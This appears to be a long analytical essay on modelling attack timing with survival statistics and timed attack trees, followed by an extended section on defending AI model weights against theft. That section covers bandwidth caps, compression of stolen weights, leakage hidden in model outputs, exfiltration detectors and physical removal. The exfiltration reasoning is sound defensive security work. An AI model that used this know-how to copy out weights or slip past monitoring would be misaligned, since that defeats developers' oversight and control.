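Analysts of experiments like this have to account for teams that never succeed. Suppose a breach takes 20 hours on average, with an exponential distribution, and every team stops after 20 hours. About 63% of the teams will succeed, taking 8.4 hours on average. An analyst who left out the unsuccessful teams would conclude that the attack was more than twice as fast as it is.

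Statisticians call the unfinished attempts censored. The analyst knows that they would have taken more than 20 hours, but not how much more. With an exponential distribution, the correction is simple:

estimated mean = total hours worked by all teams / number of breaches.

A hundred such teams would work for about 1,260 hours and achieve about 63 breaches, which gives the correct figure of 20 hours.

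### More than 260,000 computers

Holm (2014), in *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System*, tested the exponential distribution on far more data: the intrusions detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. The times between intrusions would be exponentially distributed if intrusions occurred independently at a constant rate (a Poisson process), but a log-normal distribution fitted them significantly better. A Pareto distribution, which has an even heavier upper tail, was the best fit for the time until a computer's first intrusion.

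Holm's result doesn't contradict the student experiment. In the earlier example, averaging exponentials over a gamma distribution of rates produced the survival curve (10/(10 + *t*))², which is a Pareto distribution. Each computer could therefore have its own constant rate, and intrusion times across the whole population would still follow a Pareto distribution, provided some computers were much more exposed than others. The result is evidence against a single rate for all computers, the assumption behind the most optimistic figures in that example.

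Holm also found that repeat intrusions came faster than earlier ones. The first intruder may leave something behind that helps the next, or the computers with many intrusions may have been the easiest to break into from the start. The later gaps come mostly from those computers, and their gaps are necessarily short. A computer with ten intrusions in three years, for example, must have had an average gap of less than four months. To separate the two explanations, an analyst would have to compare early and late gaps on the same computer.

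The times in this study are measured in calendar time, which includes periods when nobody is attacking. The data are therefore useful for predicting how many intrusions an organisation should expect next year, but much less useful for estimating how long a determined attacker would need for one step in an attack tree.

### A formula and its constants

McQueen and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory in the United States had to estimate how much a set of security improvements had reduced the risk to a small industrial control system. Their formula gives the mean time a determined attacker needs to compromise one component, based on the number of known flaws in it and the attacker's skill.

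It covers three situations. The attacker may already have an exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of a flaw, for one of the component's known flaws. If not, the attacker tries to find or write one. If that also fails, or the component has no known flaws, the attacker waits for a new flaw. With mean times t₁, t₂ and t₃ for these situations, the overall mean is

T = t₁P₁ + t₂(1 − P₁)(1 − u) + t₃u(1 − P₁),

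where P₁ is the probability of having an exploit ready and *u* is the probability that the attacker can't use any of the known flaws. McQueen and colleagues calculate the first of these as

P₁ = 1 − e^(−vm/k),

where *v* is the number of flaws in the component, *m* is the number of exploits the attacker has, and *k* is the number of known flaws in all software. The constants came from very different places:

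| Constant | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Time to use a ready exploit | 8 hours, counted as 1 day | The student experiments and a remark by another researcher that preparing an attack takes "a few days" |
| Time for each attempt to find or write an exploit | 5.8 days | Average gap between the announcement of a flaw and the release of exploit code, in a 2004 Symantec report |
| Time between new flaws | 30.42 days | Published data on operating systems |
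| Known flaws in all software | 9,447 | A public database |
| Exploits the attacker has | 50 for a novice, 450 for an expert | A website that offered 50 easy exploits; the higher figures are assumptions |
| Share of flaws the attacker can use | 15% for a novice, 100% for an expert | One expert's judgement of 20 flaws |

McQueen and colleagues got the eight hours by doubling the four hours of the two-person teams. They weren't sure whether the four hours were the team's total or each member's time. They did this "somewhat arbitrarily", in their own words, partly because doubling brought the figure closer to a few days.

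The control system's weakest component had 19 relevant flaws. An expert has a ready exploit for at least one of them with probability 1 − e^(−0.905), or 60%, and can always write one otherwise, so *u* is zero. The mean time is

0.595 × 1 + 0.405 × 5.8 = 2.9 days.

The improvements cut the number of serious vulnerabilities across the whole system from 154 to 21, but the weakest component still had 11 vulnerabilities. An expert needs 3.8 days to compromise that component, less than a day longer than before, so the 86% drop in serious vulnerabilities overstates how much more secure the system became.

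According to the formula, removing the last flaw delays the expert more than removing all the others together. Reducing the number of flaws from 19 to 1 raises the time the expert needs from 2.9 days to 5.6. Removing the last one raises it to 21 days, because the expert then has to wait for a new flaw.

The 21-day estimate is probably too low even on McQueen and colleagues' own assumptions. They assume that new flaws appear at random at a constant average rate, so the time since the last flaw doesn't affect the wait for the next one. The average wait is therefore the full 30.42 days whenever the attack starts, and adding 5.8 days for the exploit gives 36 days. They instead halve the 30.42 days, reasoning that an attack starts, on average, halfway between one flaw and the next, which would be right if flaws appeared at regular intervals.

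The novice's figures are also inconsistent. The published chart shows the novice taking 55.5 days before the improvements and 79.1 after, but the constants in the text give about 34 and 51. McQueen and colleagues report that the improvements raised the time by 13% to 30%, depending on skill, but their chart shows a 43% rise for the novice. The figures for the more skilled attackers agree with the formula.

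McQueen and colleagues give a novice's mean time as 193.4 days for a component with no known flaws. That figure depends on the share of flaws a novice can use, which was 3 in a sample of 20. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 3% to 38%, and the mean time could be anywhere from 71 days to two and a half years.

They acknowledged most of the weaknesses, including that nobody had validated the estimates and that they had wrongly assumed exploits were spread evenly over all flaws, when attackers are more likely to have exploits for widespread software. *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* (Zieger, Freiling and Kossakowski, 2018) later revised the metric to address mathematical shortcomings. *Estimating the Time-To-Compromise of Exploiting Industrial Control System Vulnerabilities* (Rencelj Ling and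 Ekstedt) updated it for industrial systems, but even a better formula needs measured times as input.

### What security companies measure

The companies that investigate break-ins have the most recent measurements. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Palo Alto Networks bases its annual report on more than 750 incidents in 50 countries (Milburn, 2026). Breakout time, a measure that the security company CrowdStrike popularised, is the time from an attacker's first access to the first move to another machine. Security Today (2026) covers the latest breakout times, and SC Media reports slightly older figures from ReliaQuest.

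| Interval | Figure | Earlier figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First access to another machine | 29 minutes on average | – | Security Today |
| First access to another machine | 48 minutes on average | – | SC Media |
| First access to start of data theft | 4 minutes in some cases | – | Security Today |
| First access to sensitive data | 4 hours 29 minutes on average | – | SC Media |
| Speed of data theft | About 72 minutes | 5 hours | Milburn |
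| First access to hand-off to a second group | 22 seconds (median) | More than 8 hours in 2022 | Mandiant |
| First access to detection | 14 days (median) | 11 days in 2024 | Mandiant |

All these companies sell protection against the attacks they describe, and alarming results help them sell it. Mandiant, which belongs to Google, recommends Google's own security framework in its report. Few others see as many break-ins, and the companies' commercial interest is no reason to think their numbers are false. But each company chooses which interval to measure and which result to put in the headline.

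An average of 29 minutes also doesn't show how many attackers are much faster. If breakout times were exponentially distributed, 29% of attackers would reach a second machine within ten minutes and 63% within 29. A traditional benchmark for defenders allows one minute to detect an intrusion, ten to investigate it and 60 to remove the intruder. A team that just meets this benchmark finishes after 71 minutes, by which time 91% of these attackers would have reached a second machine. If a few very slow cases raise the average, the share of fast attackers is even higher.

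The hand-off time fell from eight hours to 22 seconds because, as Kutscher (2026) explains in *M-Trends 2026*, the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the original break-in. Previously it would sell the access later on an underground market. A timed attack tree should reflect this change by removing the "sell access" step, not by speeding it up. Any further fall from 22 seconds would make no practical difference.

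Kutscher, a vice president at Mandiant, also reports a mean time to exploit of about −7 days, meaning that attackers now start using a flaw, on average, a week before the software's maker releases a patch. This figure is the gap between those two events and doesn't account for when the attackers began work, so it can't be used as the duration of an attack step. McQueen and colleagues used a similar measure, 5.8 days, for the time it takes to write an exploit. Replacing 5.8 with −7 in their formula gives a time of about −2 days for an expert to compromise the weakest component.

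The companies differ on how much AI has contributed to the speed. Milburn suggests attackers' use of AI as a possible cause of the fall from five hours to 72 minutes. Mandiant observed attackers using language models for reconnaissance, deceptive messages and malware, including one program that used an AI tool already installed on the victim's computer to look for login tokens. But Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI", and attributed the vast majority to human and systemic failures. A yearly figure can fall because each attacker gets faster, because slow attackers become a smaller share of the cases, or because an arrangement like the prepared hand-off removes a step. Isolating the effect of AI would require timing similar attacks with and without it.

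### What stops the clock

Dwell time depends as much on the defenders as on the attackers. A spy may copy everything on the first day and remain undetected for another year. Dwell time therefore covers most of the defenders' response window, while measures such as the 72-minute figure give the attacker's time.

Dwell time is an imperfect measure even of detection. In 14% of Mandiant's investigations, the victims learned of the intrusion from the attackers. In ransomware cases, where the attackers want to be paid, the share was 44%. Dwell time in such cases ends when the attackers choose to announce themselves, so it shows only that the defenders would have needed longer to detect the intrusion.

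Suppose detection takes 20 days on average and attackers who are left alone send a ransom note after 20 days on average, both with exponential distributions. Dwell time ends with whichever comes first, so it averages 10 days. If the attackers speed up to an average of five days, average dwell time falls to four days. A company that tracked only dwell time would wrongly conclude that its security team had become faster.

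The correction is the same as for the students. In the first case, 100 intrusions last 1,000 days in total, and the defenders detect 50 of them. Dividing 1,000 by 50 gives the true detection time of 20 days. This correction only works if the analyst knows who ended each intrusion, and if attackers don't speed up or slow down depending on how close they are to being caught.

Undiscovered intrusions are missing from the records, and no formula can recover them. Intrusions discovered late are also underrepresented when attacks are becoming more common. If the number of new intrusions doubles every year, the year-long intrusions discovered today began when half as many were starting, so a count of this year's discoveries contains only half as many of them, relative to short intrusions, as it should.

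Long intrusions may also be recorded as shorter than they were, because many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. Mandiant warns that this can leave investigators unable to find out how the attackers got in. Investigators may then have to date the intrusion from the earliest surviving trace.

Better detection can increase recorded dwell time. The share of victims who discovered the intrusion themselves rose from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2025. If some of them searched for and found old intrusions, those discoveries would have added long cases to the records. The rise from 11 days to 14 is therefore not clear evidence that defenders got worse.

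### From two numbers to a curve

An analyst who wants to use dwell times in a model needs a whole distribution. A median and one upper percentile are enough to fit a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows the normal bell curve. Its CDF is

F(t) = Φ((ln t − μ)/σ),

where Φ is the CDF of the standard normal distribution.

Mandiant's median dwell time of 14 days gives one point on the distribution, but estimating a second requires an assumption. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases of North Korean IT workers hired under false identities. Espionage groups made up 16% of the attackers Mandiant observed. If the two kinds of case together made up a fifth of all incidents, half of those, or 10% of all incidents, lasted longer than 122 days. This estimate ignores any ordinary crimes that lasted as long.

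The median gives μ = ln 14 = 2.64. The 90th percentile of the standard normal distribution is 1.28, so

σ = (ln 122 − ln 14)/1.28 = 1.69.

A Markov chain can't use a log-normal directly, so it needs a phase-type distribution that fits the same two numbers. The simplest one starts in one of two states. With probability 0.2, the intrusion is slow and ends at a rate of ln 2/122, or 0.0057 per day, which gives it a median of 122 days. With probability 0.8, it is fast and ends at a rate *r*, which follows from the overall median:

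0.8e^(−14r) + 0.2e^(−14 × 0.0057) = 0.5.

The solution is *r* = 0.0665 per day, which gives a mean of 15 days. With these rates, 10% of intrusions last longer than 122 days, as required.

A Pareto distribution with the survival curve (14.55/(14.55 + *t*))^1.028 also fits both numbers. An exponential has only one parameter, so it can match the median but not the percentile:

| Dwell time longer than | Exponential | Two-state chain | Log-normal | Pareto |
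|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 23% | 28% | 33% | 32% |
| 122 days | 0.2% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 year | Under 0.001% | 2.5% | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| 2 years | Under 0.001% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 3 years | Under 0.001% | 0.04% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

An exponential distribution clearly does not fit measured intrusion times. Mandiant found that cases involving the BRICKSTORM backdoor lasted 393 days on average, but under an exponential distribution with a median of 14 days, only about one intrusion in 300 million would last that long.

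The other three agree closely up to a year and then diverge. A company that keeps its logs for two years would expect to lose the beginning of one intrusion in 300 under the chain, but one in 60 under the Pareto. Adding phases can bring the chain closer to the log-normal over any chosen range, but beyond that range the tail of a finite-state chain always falls off exponentially.

The mean dwell times differ even more, at 47 days for the chain, 58 for the log-normal and more than 500 for the Pareto, although all three have the same median and 90th percentile. An analyst who needs the mean, for example to estimate the total days intruders spend in a company's network, can't get it from two percentiles without guessing the shape of the tail.

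Unlike a smooth curve, the two-state chain has states that correspond to kinds of attacker, so it can help explain why the median rose. Espionage groups' share of the attackers Mandiant observed doubled in 2025, from 8% to 16%. In the chain, halving the slow share alone, from 20% to 10%, lowers the median from 14 days to 12. Most of the rise from 11 days could therefore come from a different mix of attackers, without any of them becoming harder to detect. Mandiant's report also suggests this explanation, whereas Kutscher's article gives more weight to attackers' growing skill at evading defences.

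The fits differ widely at short times. The chain gives a 0.3% chance of detecting an intruder within 72 minutes, and the log-normal gives 0.04%. Neither figure is a fair estimate for a well-defended company. If security software blocks an intruder within minutes, the company has little reason to call in Mandiant, so the quickest detections hardly ever enter the records. To learn how often its defenders would stop an hour-long theft, a company has to time them itself in exercises with hired attackers.

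## Stealing model weights before defenders respond

A security team that has measured how long its response takes still has to work out how often it will respond before a thief has a usable copy of the model weights. Statisticians call this a competing risks problem, in which two events can happen and whichever happens first prevents the other.

### The chance of finishing first

Suppose the defenders detect and stop attacks at a constant rate μ, starting from the attacker's first action. The chance that they have not yet stopped an attack after *t* days is e^(−μt), so an attack that takes exactly *T* days succeeds with probability e^(−μT). If *T* varies and doesn't depend on the defenders' speed, the chance of success is the average of e^(−μT) over all possible durations:

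P = E[e^(−μT)] = ∫₀^∞ e^(−μt) f(t) dt

Here f is the density of the time to compromise. This integral is the Laplace transform of *T*, with the response rate μ in place of *s*. APHzip uses the same kind of transform to shorten Markov chains.

For a tree that an analyst has turned into a Markov chain, the integral has an exact solution. The density of a phase-type distribution is f(t) = α·exp(At)·**a**, where α and A are again the starting probabilities and the matrix of rates. The column **a** = −A**1** lists the rate at which each state leads directly to the goal. Multiplying exp(At) by e^(−μt) gives exp(−(μI − A)t). The integral of e^(−ct) from zero to infinity is 1/c, and in the same way the integral of this matrix exponential is an inverse matrix. The attacker's chance is therefore

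P = α(μI − A)⁻¹**a**.

The μ in this expression gives every state an extra exit, through which the defenders remove the attacker. For the server that requires both a password and a token, and a response that takes five days on average, the expression gives the same 40% as before. If the defenders are more likely to notice some stages than others, the analyst can replace μI with a diagonal matrix with a separate rate for each state.

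### A theft in four stages

Suppose a thief has to complete four stages in order before copying can begin. Each stage takes an exponentially distributed time with a mean of 2 days, and the defenders' response averages 10 days. The matrix μI − A then has 0.6 along its diagonal and −0.5 just above it. The top-right entry of its inverse is 0.5³/0.6⁴, and the last stage leads to the goal at a rate of 0.5, so

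P = 0.5⁴/0.6⁴ = 0.48.

For stages in sequence, the thief's chance of success is the product of the chances of finishing each stage before the defenders respond. Each side's chance of moving first is again its share of the total rate, so the thief finishes each stage in time with probability 0.5/0.6, or 83%, and all four with probability 48%. The thief needs 8 days on average and the defenders need 10, yet the thief loses slightly more often than not, because a response at a constant rate often comes much sooner than its average time.

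The shortcut doesn't work for steps that run in parallel. A thief who has to complete two of these stages succeeds 69% of the time if they run one after the other, but 76% of the time if they run in parallel under a plain AND gate.

Halving the average response time to 5 days cuts the thief's chance of success from 48% to 26%, and a 2-day average cuts it to 6%. To keep it below 10%, the defenders must respond in 2.5 days on average. If the average response stays at 10 days, each extra 2-day stage in the attack removes only a sixth of the remaining risk, so it would take nine more stages to get below 10%.

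### Why variation can help the thief

An analyst might know only that the four stages take an average of 8 days in total. Treating that total as a single exponential wait gives the thief a 56% chance of success, while treating it as exactly 8 days gives 45%. The true figure, 48%, is in between because four waits in a row vary less than a single exponential wait with the same mean, but still vary.

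The curve e^(−μt) falls steeply at first and then flattens. Suppose half of all attacks take 2 days and the other half take 14. The fast ones succeed 82% of the time and the slow ones 25%, which averages 53%. An attack that always takes 8 days succeeds only 45% of the time, because taking six days less raises the chance of success by 37 percentage points, while taking six days more lowers it by only 20.

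Jensen's inequality, a theorem from 1906, extends this to every distribution. For a curve that bends upwards, the average of its values is never less than its value at the average:

E[e^(−μT)] ≥ e^(−μE[T])

The lowest possible risk for an attack that averages 8 days is therefore 45%. An analyst who knows only the mean can't use that figure as a best estimate.

This argument needs a constant response rate. If the defenders always take the same time to respond, variation can work either way:

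| Attack with a mean of 8 days | Response averages 10 days at a constant rate | Response always takes 10 days | Response always takes 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes 8 days | 45% | 100% | 0% |
| Four exponential stages | 48% | 73% | 24% |
| One exponential wait | 56% | 71% | 46% |

A thief who can reliably steal the weights in eight days gains nothing from variation in the attack time if defenders take 10 days to respond. If defenders take five days, the thief can succeed only if the attack goes unusually fast.

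With a fixed response window, the risk is the CDF of the attack's completion time, evaluated at the end of the window. Pekergin and Tan (2021), in *Quantitative Analysis of Attack Defense Trees*, check whether the probability of compromise at a given time is below a critical threshold.

### Detection comes before mitigation

In the countermeasure trees of Kumar and colleagues, detection starts when the attack does, and mitigation starts once detection has succeeded. Detection and mitigation times are exponentially distributed, with rates λ₁ and λ₂ respectively. The countermeasure blocks its attack step when mitigation is complete.

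If one such countermeasure covers the whole theft, the thief's chance follows from two values of the Laplace transform. Writing L(μ) for E[e^(−μT)], it is

P = [λ₂L(λ₁) − λ₁L(λ₂)] / (λ₂ − λ₁).

Suppose detection averages 8 days and mitigation averages 2. For the four-stage theft, L(0.125) is 0.41 and L(0.5) is 0.0625, so the thief succeeds 53% of the time. This is higher than the 48% found for a single wait with the same 10-day average, because two waits in a row are rarely both short. If detection and mitigation average 5 days each, the thief succeeds 56% of the time.

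Mitigation can also fail. In an analysis of an insider attack that did not model time, Kumar and colleagues found that detection lowered the attacker's chance of success if mitigation was perfect, and that imperfect mitigation raised it again. In the four-stage theft with a single 10-day response, the thief's chance of success rises from 48% to 59% if one response in five fails and the defenders get no second attempt.

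If a working countermeasure ends the attack for good, Kumar and colleagues' conclusion that ample time guarantees success can't hold. With a perfect 10-day response, the chance that the four-stage theft has succeeded levels off at 48%, however long the thief waits.

### Sending the attacker back

A defender's response may undo only the attacker's latest progress. *A Stochastic Framework for Quantitative Analysis of Attack-Defense Trees* (Jhawar, Lounis and Mauw, 2016) models such responses by translating an attack–defence tree into a continuous-time Markov chain. An attack–defence tree is an attack tree with extra nodes for the defenders' actions. In the chain, an attack step and its countermeasure form a loop. The attacker completes the step at one rate, and the countermeasure can undo it at another until the attacker moves on. For example, changing a password forces an attacker who has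 guessed the old one to start guessing again.

Their example is an attack on a networked server, with rates that they chose arbitrarily:

| Defences | Success by time 5 | Mean time to success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 1.95 |
| Making the target hard to identify | 91% | 2.45 |
| The same, with frequent patches and password changes | 86% | 2.82 |

Jhawar and colleagues attribute the small effect to defence rates that were too close to the attack rates. The model also limits what defences can do, because none of them ever ends the attack and so the attacker always succeeds eventually.

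After an initial scan, the attacker can either guess a password or exploit a flaw. Under their OR gate, the attacker abandons one route as soon as the other makes progress. The mean attack time is 1.95 with both routes, but it would be 1 + 2/3 + 1/5 = 1.87 with only the password route. Oddly, adding a second way in makes the server look slightly safer, as it did for the memoryless attacker on the Unix network.

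The loop is useful for showing what happens when defenders remove an intruder without closing the way in. Suppose each response to the four-stage theft only sends the thief back to the first stage, and the thief starts again at once. The mean time to success is then

(1/0.482 − 1)/0.1 = 10.7 days.

The thief fails 52% of the time if the defenders' response ends the attack, whereas a response that only resets the attack delays the thief by an average of 2.7 days.

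### Sending a terabyte

After the four stages, the thief still has to send the weights somewhere. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so a connection that carries a billion bits per second (1 Gbit/s) needs 8,000 seconds. The transfer takes a nearly fixed time, so the chance of finishing it before the defenders respond is e^(−μT). A constant response rate has no memory, so this chance can be multiplied by the 48% for the earlier stages. With a response that still averages 10 days, the results are:

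| Connection | Time to send one terabyte | Chance of completing the transfer | Chance for the whole theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 99% | 48% |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 91% | 44% |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | About 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 22,000 |

Cutting the bandwidth from 1 Gbit/s to 100 Mbit/s lowers the overall risk by only four percentage points. A cap has little effect until the transfer takes a substantial part of the response time, and then the risk drops quickly. To reduce the chance of completing the transfer to 1%, the defenders have to cap the bandwidth at 2 Mbit/s, which makes the transfer take 46 days.

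The figure of 1 in 10,000 is the least reliable in the table because it depends on the exponential distribution holding for months. Under the log-normal distribution fitted to Mandiant's dwell times, 13% of intrusions would last longer than 93 days.

The same figure also assumes that the cap covers every way out and that somebody is watching. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the thief finds a route that nobody monitors. The chance of getting the weights out is then

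0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.0001 ≈ 10%.

This risk is about a thousand times higher than before. Tightening the cap further would barely change it, but halving the chance that such a route exists would halve it.

### A published model with one stage

The published work closest to a timed attack tree for weight theft appears to be that of Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. Their model is not a tree and has only one stage. The thief already has access to the weights and only has to get them out over the network. The chance of success is

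(1 − p)^T,

where *p* is the probability of detection per day and *T* is the number of days the transfer takes. This is e^(−μT) with time counted in whole days.

Brown and colleagues set *p* at 0.1%, so the defenders would take about 1,000 days on average to notice. They call the value highly situational and assume that thieves would adjust their activity to keep it low. Their main interest is compression, which they estimate could shorten a transfer from months to days.

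How much that helps the thief depends on *p*. If *p* is 0.1% a day, cutting a transfer from 120 days to 4 raises the chance of success from 89% to 99.6%, so the thief would probably have succeeded anyway. If defenders take 10 days on average to respond, the same cut raises it from about 1 in 160,000 to 67%. Compression therefore matters most for developers whose detection is already good.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that in their model, sending more data per day doesn't make detection more likely. The model therefore can't show what a thief gains by slowing down.

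### Limits on outbound data

Developers can make the transfer slower on purpose. The research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights*, which assumes that the most capable models take up terabytes and will keep growing. It defines five security levels, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the one below. The top three include limits on how much data may leave:

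| Security level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Example limit | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Insiders and outside hacking organisations | 1% of the size of the weights per year, for researchers who run their own code on them | 100 years |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 5% per year over all network connections, enforced by hardware | 20 years |
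| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 50 GB per month from an isolated network | 20 months |

The SL5 limit looks the loosest for a model of this size, but it covers everything that leaves the isolated network, including documents and storage devices. Several people have to approve each release, and SL5 also includes all the controls from the levels below.

One of RAND's examples exceeds RAND's own 1% limit. For SL3, RAND suggests a monthly quota of 1 GB for each approved researcher and a maximum of, say, 50 accounts. Together, those accounts could take out 600 GB a year, or 60% of a one-terabyte model. A thief with one account would need more than 80 years to take the whole model, so the quota protects well against one dishonest researcher but poorly against someone who controls many accounts.

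The experts disagreed sharply about limits on output. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful for preventing theft and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and seriously disruptive.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had introduced "preliminary" limits on outbound bandwidth, among more than 100 new security controls. It did not publish the limits but described them as more experimental than its other measures, most of which follow established practice. Anthropic expects to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who has otherwise compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone notices.

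These limits lengthen the transfer and raise μ by making unusual traffic easier to spot. Anthropic reported that setting them up had forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which had already improved detection. It also began granting staff access to the weights only for limited periods and with a second person's approval. In a tree, access that expires is a completed step that can be reversed, as in the chains of Jhawar and colleagues.

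Anthropic groups its six kinds of attack into three phases: getting in, gaining wider access, and finding and removing the data. These phases could be the main sequence of steps in a timed attack tree, but Anthropic gives no durations for them. Its safeguards were not designed to stop state attackers who target the company specifically.

### A cap that does not rely on detection

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (March 2026), turns RAND's highest security level into detailed requirements. It places the weights in isolated enclaves inside a network with no outside connections. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, which is meant to prevent theft even if nobody detects the attempt.

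Under such a cap, the attacker has to finish copying the weights before they lose their value, rather than before the defenders respond. If a one-terabyte model is worth stealing for two years, a cap of 127 kbit/s delays a full copy until it is no longer worth having. Thiergart and colleagues leave each organisation to choose a cap that suits the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

They say this works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave. To keep those outputs small, they suggest processing results inside the enclave and removing the model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer out.

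Their enclaves mainly serve a developer's internal research. A public service sends out far more data. Brown and colleagues cite a 2024 statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. At six bytes per word, that is 600 GB of text a day. A cap high enough to allow that much output would also allow a terabyte of weights to leave in 40 hours. Brown and colleagues mention a proposal by Ryan Greenblatt to compress the outputs, which would allow a lower cap, but the total would still be large.

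Defenders of a public service therefore also need to limit how much stolen data could be hidden in genuine responses. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose checking that each response really came from the expected model running correctly. They treat the theft as a game between attacker and defender and calculate an upper limit on how much data the attacker could steal this way. If hidden data could make up at most 1% of those 600 GB a day, stealing the terabyte would take 167 days instead of 40 hours.

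Even a very low rate of false alarms adds up when defenders check millions of responses. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) presents a test that defenders can apply after every response while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level. In trials with four models, the test quickly caught the cruder attacks. It missed some more sophisticated ones within 250 responses, but these leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token (a word fragment).

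At 0.03 bits per token, sending a terabyte of weights would take about 270 trillion tokens, but sending a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500, the length of a long article. A developer whose weights could be copied out in encrypted form therefore can't rely on their size to protect them, and has to guard the key in some other way.

### Smaller copies

All these calculations assume that the thief needs the whole terabyte. RAND recommends assuming much less. Models often store each weight in 16 bits, but a 4-bit version still performs decently. Many models also consist of partly separate "experts", and RAND warns that as little as a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. With the cap at 1 Mbit/s and a response that averages 10 days, the thief's chance of completing the transfer changes as follows:

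| What the thief needs | Size | Transfer time | Chance of completing the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full 16-bit weights | 1 TB | 93 days | About 1 in 10,000 |
| A 4-bit version | 250 GB | 23 days | 10% |
| A quarter of the 4-bit version | 62.5 GB | 5.8 days | 56% |
| A copy compressed a hundredfold | 10 GB | 22 hours | 91% |

RAND advises assuming that the effective size of the weights is at least ten times smaller than their size in memory, and preferably even smaller. If outbound data were capped at 5% of the weights' size per year, a thief would need 20 years to take the full weights but only 15 months to take a quarter of a 4-bit version. If the thief could compress the weights a hundredfold, the cap needed to delay the theft for two years would fall from 127 kbit/s to about 1.3 kbit/s.

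The hundredfold figure comes from Brown and colleagues, who estimate that thieves could compress weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss. Thieves can compress weights further than usual because they don't need the compressed model to run efficiently, and they can repair a damaged copy later with further training. That repair takes time and money, but it doesn't give defenders longer to stop the theft, because it happens after the copy has left.

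The evidence for 16-fold compression is much stronger than the evidence for 100-fold. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters about 16-fold and then retrained it. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. The score of a model with 7 billion parameters fell from 70.5% to 48.5% after roughly tenfold compression, though it received only a twentieth as much retraining. Their case for much higher compression rests on a 70-billion-parameter model whose weights changed very little when compressed 160-fold, but they did not test how well that model still worked.

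Compression also uses computing power on the victim's own machines, where the defenders might notice it. Brown and colleagues left this out of their model. In a timed tree, compression would be another stage before the transfer, with its own duration and detection rate.

They also tried training a model so that its weights would be harder to compress, but this increased the compressed size by only 3% to 10%, which would lengthen a 22-hour transfer by about two hours at most. They were more hopeful about a hidden watermark that identifies when and where a copy was stolen. It requires few resources and survived some further training, though they did not test it against thieves trying to remove it. A watermark doesn't affect whether defenders respond in time, but it may help the developer find out how the weights were stolen.

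Partial theft also complicates the analysis, because there may be no single point at which the attack succeeds. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. RAND thought that 1% of the weights was probably of little use but warned that this could change. If the value of a copy is proportional to its size, stopping a transfer halfway only halves the loss. An analyst would then have to calculate the expected amount stolen as well as the probability of a complete theft.

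### Carrying the weights out

A thief can walk out with a terabyte on a pocket-sized drive in minutes, whatever the network's bandwidth. Brown and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that the thief is not physically present. In an attack tree, sending the weights over the network and carrying them out on a drive are two children of an OR gate, so a bandwidth cap slows only the network route.

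RAND therefore combines its limits with guards, searches and bans on electronic devices. At SL5, any storage device that leaves the isolated network must be too small to hold a hundredth of the full weights, which means less than 10 GB for a one-terabyte model. Limiting the size of each device is not enough, because the 62.5 GB partial copy would fit on seven of them. The monthly limit of 50 GB would spread those seven devices over two calendar months and several approvals.

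Legitimate work sometimes requires moving the weights. Under Thiergart and colleagues' draft, any transfer too large for the bandwidth cap must travel on encrypted physical media. They warn that this could make it infeasible to train one model at several sites, since the sites would have to exchange large amounts of data by courier, perhaps daily.

To steal weights from an encrypted drive, a thief needs both the drive and its key. The attack tree joins the two thefts with an AND gate, but they can happen far apart in time. A stolen drive remains useful for as long as the weights are worth having, so a key that leaks a year later can complete the theft. If defenders discover the loss, destroying their own copies of the key helps only if the thief doesn't have it yet.

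A cap also protects only the copies behind it. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. At SL3, RAND would bar outside services from accessing the weights. But Anthropic runs its models on partners' systems, and requires those partners to have equivalent security controls. A timed tree for its weights would therefore need a branch for each partner that holds a copy.

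## State attackers who choose their own pace

Brown and colleagues' model of weight theft leaves out the thief's choice of pace. Hackers who work for a government can often go slowly, and investigators have documented several campaigns in which they did. These campaigns are a hard test for timed attack trees because many of the calculations so far assume that steps are memoryless and independent of one another, that their rates never change (a stationary process) and that the attacker wants to finish quickly.

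### Five years in the same network

Volt Typhoon is a Chinese state-sponsored group that has broken into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. In *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (February 2024), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners reported signs that the group had kept its access to some victims for at least five years. They concluded that it was positioning itself to disrupt essential services in a major crisis or war.

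The early part of a typical intrusion would fit under a sequential AND gate. The group studies the organisation and its staff, exploits a flaw in an internet-facing router or firewall, and obtains an administrator's password. It then copies the account database from a domain controller, the server that checks everyone's passwords, and uses its own computers to crack the passwords.

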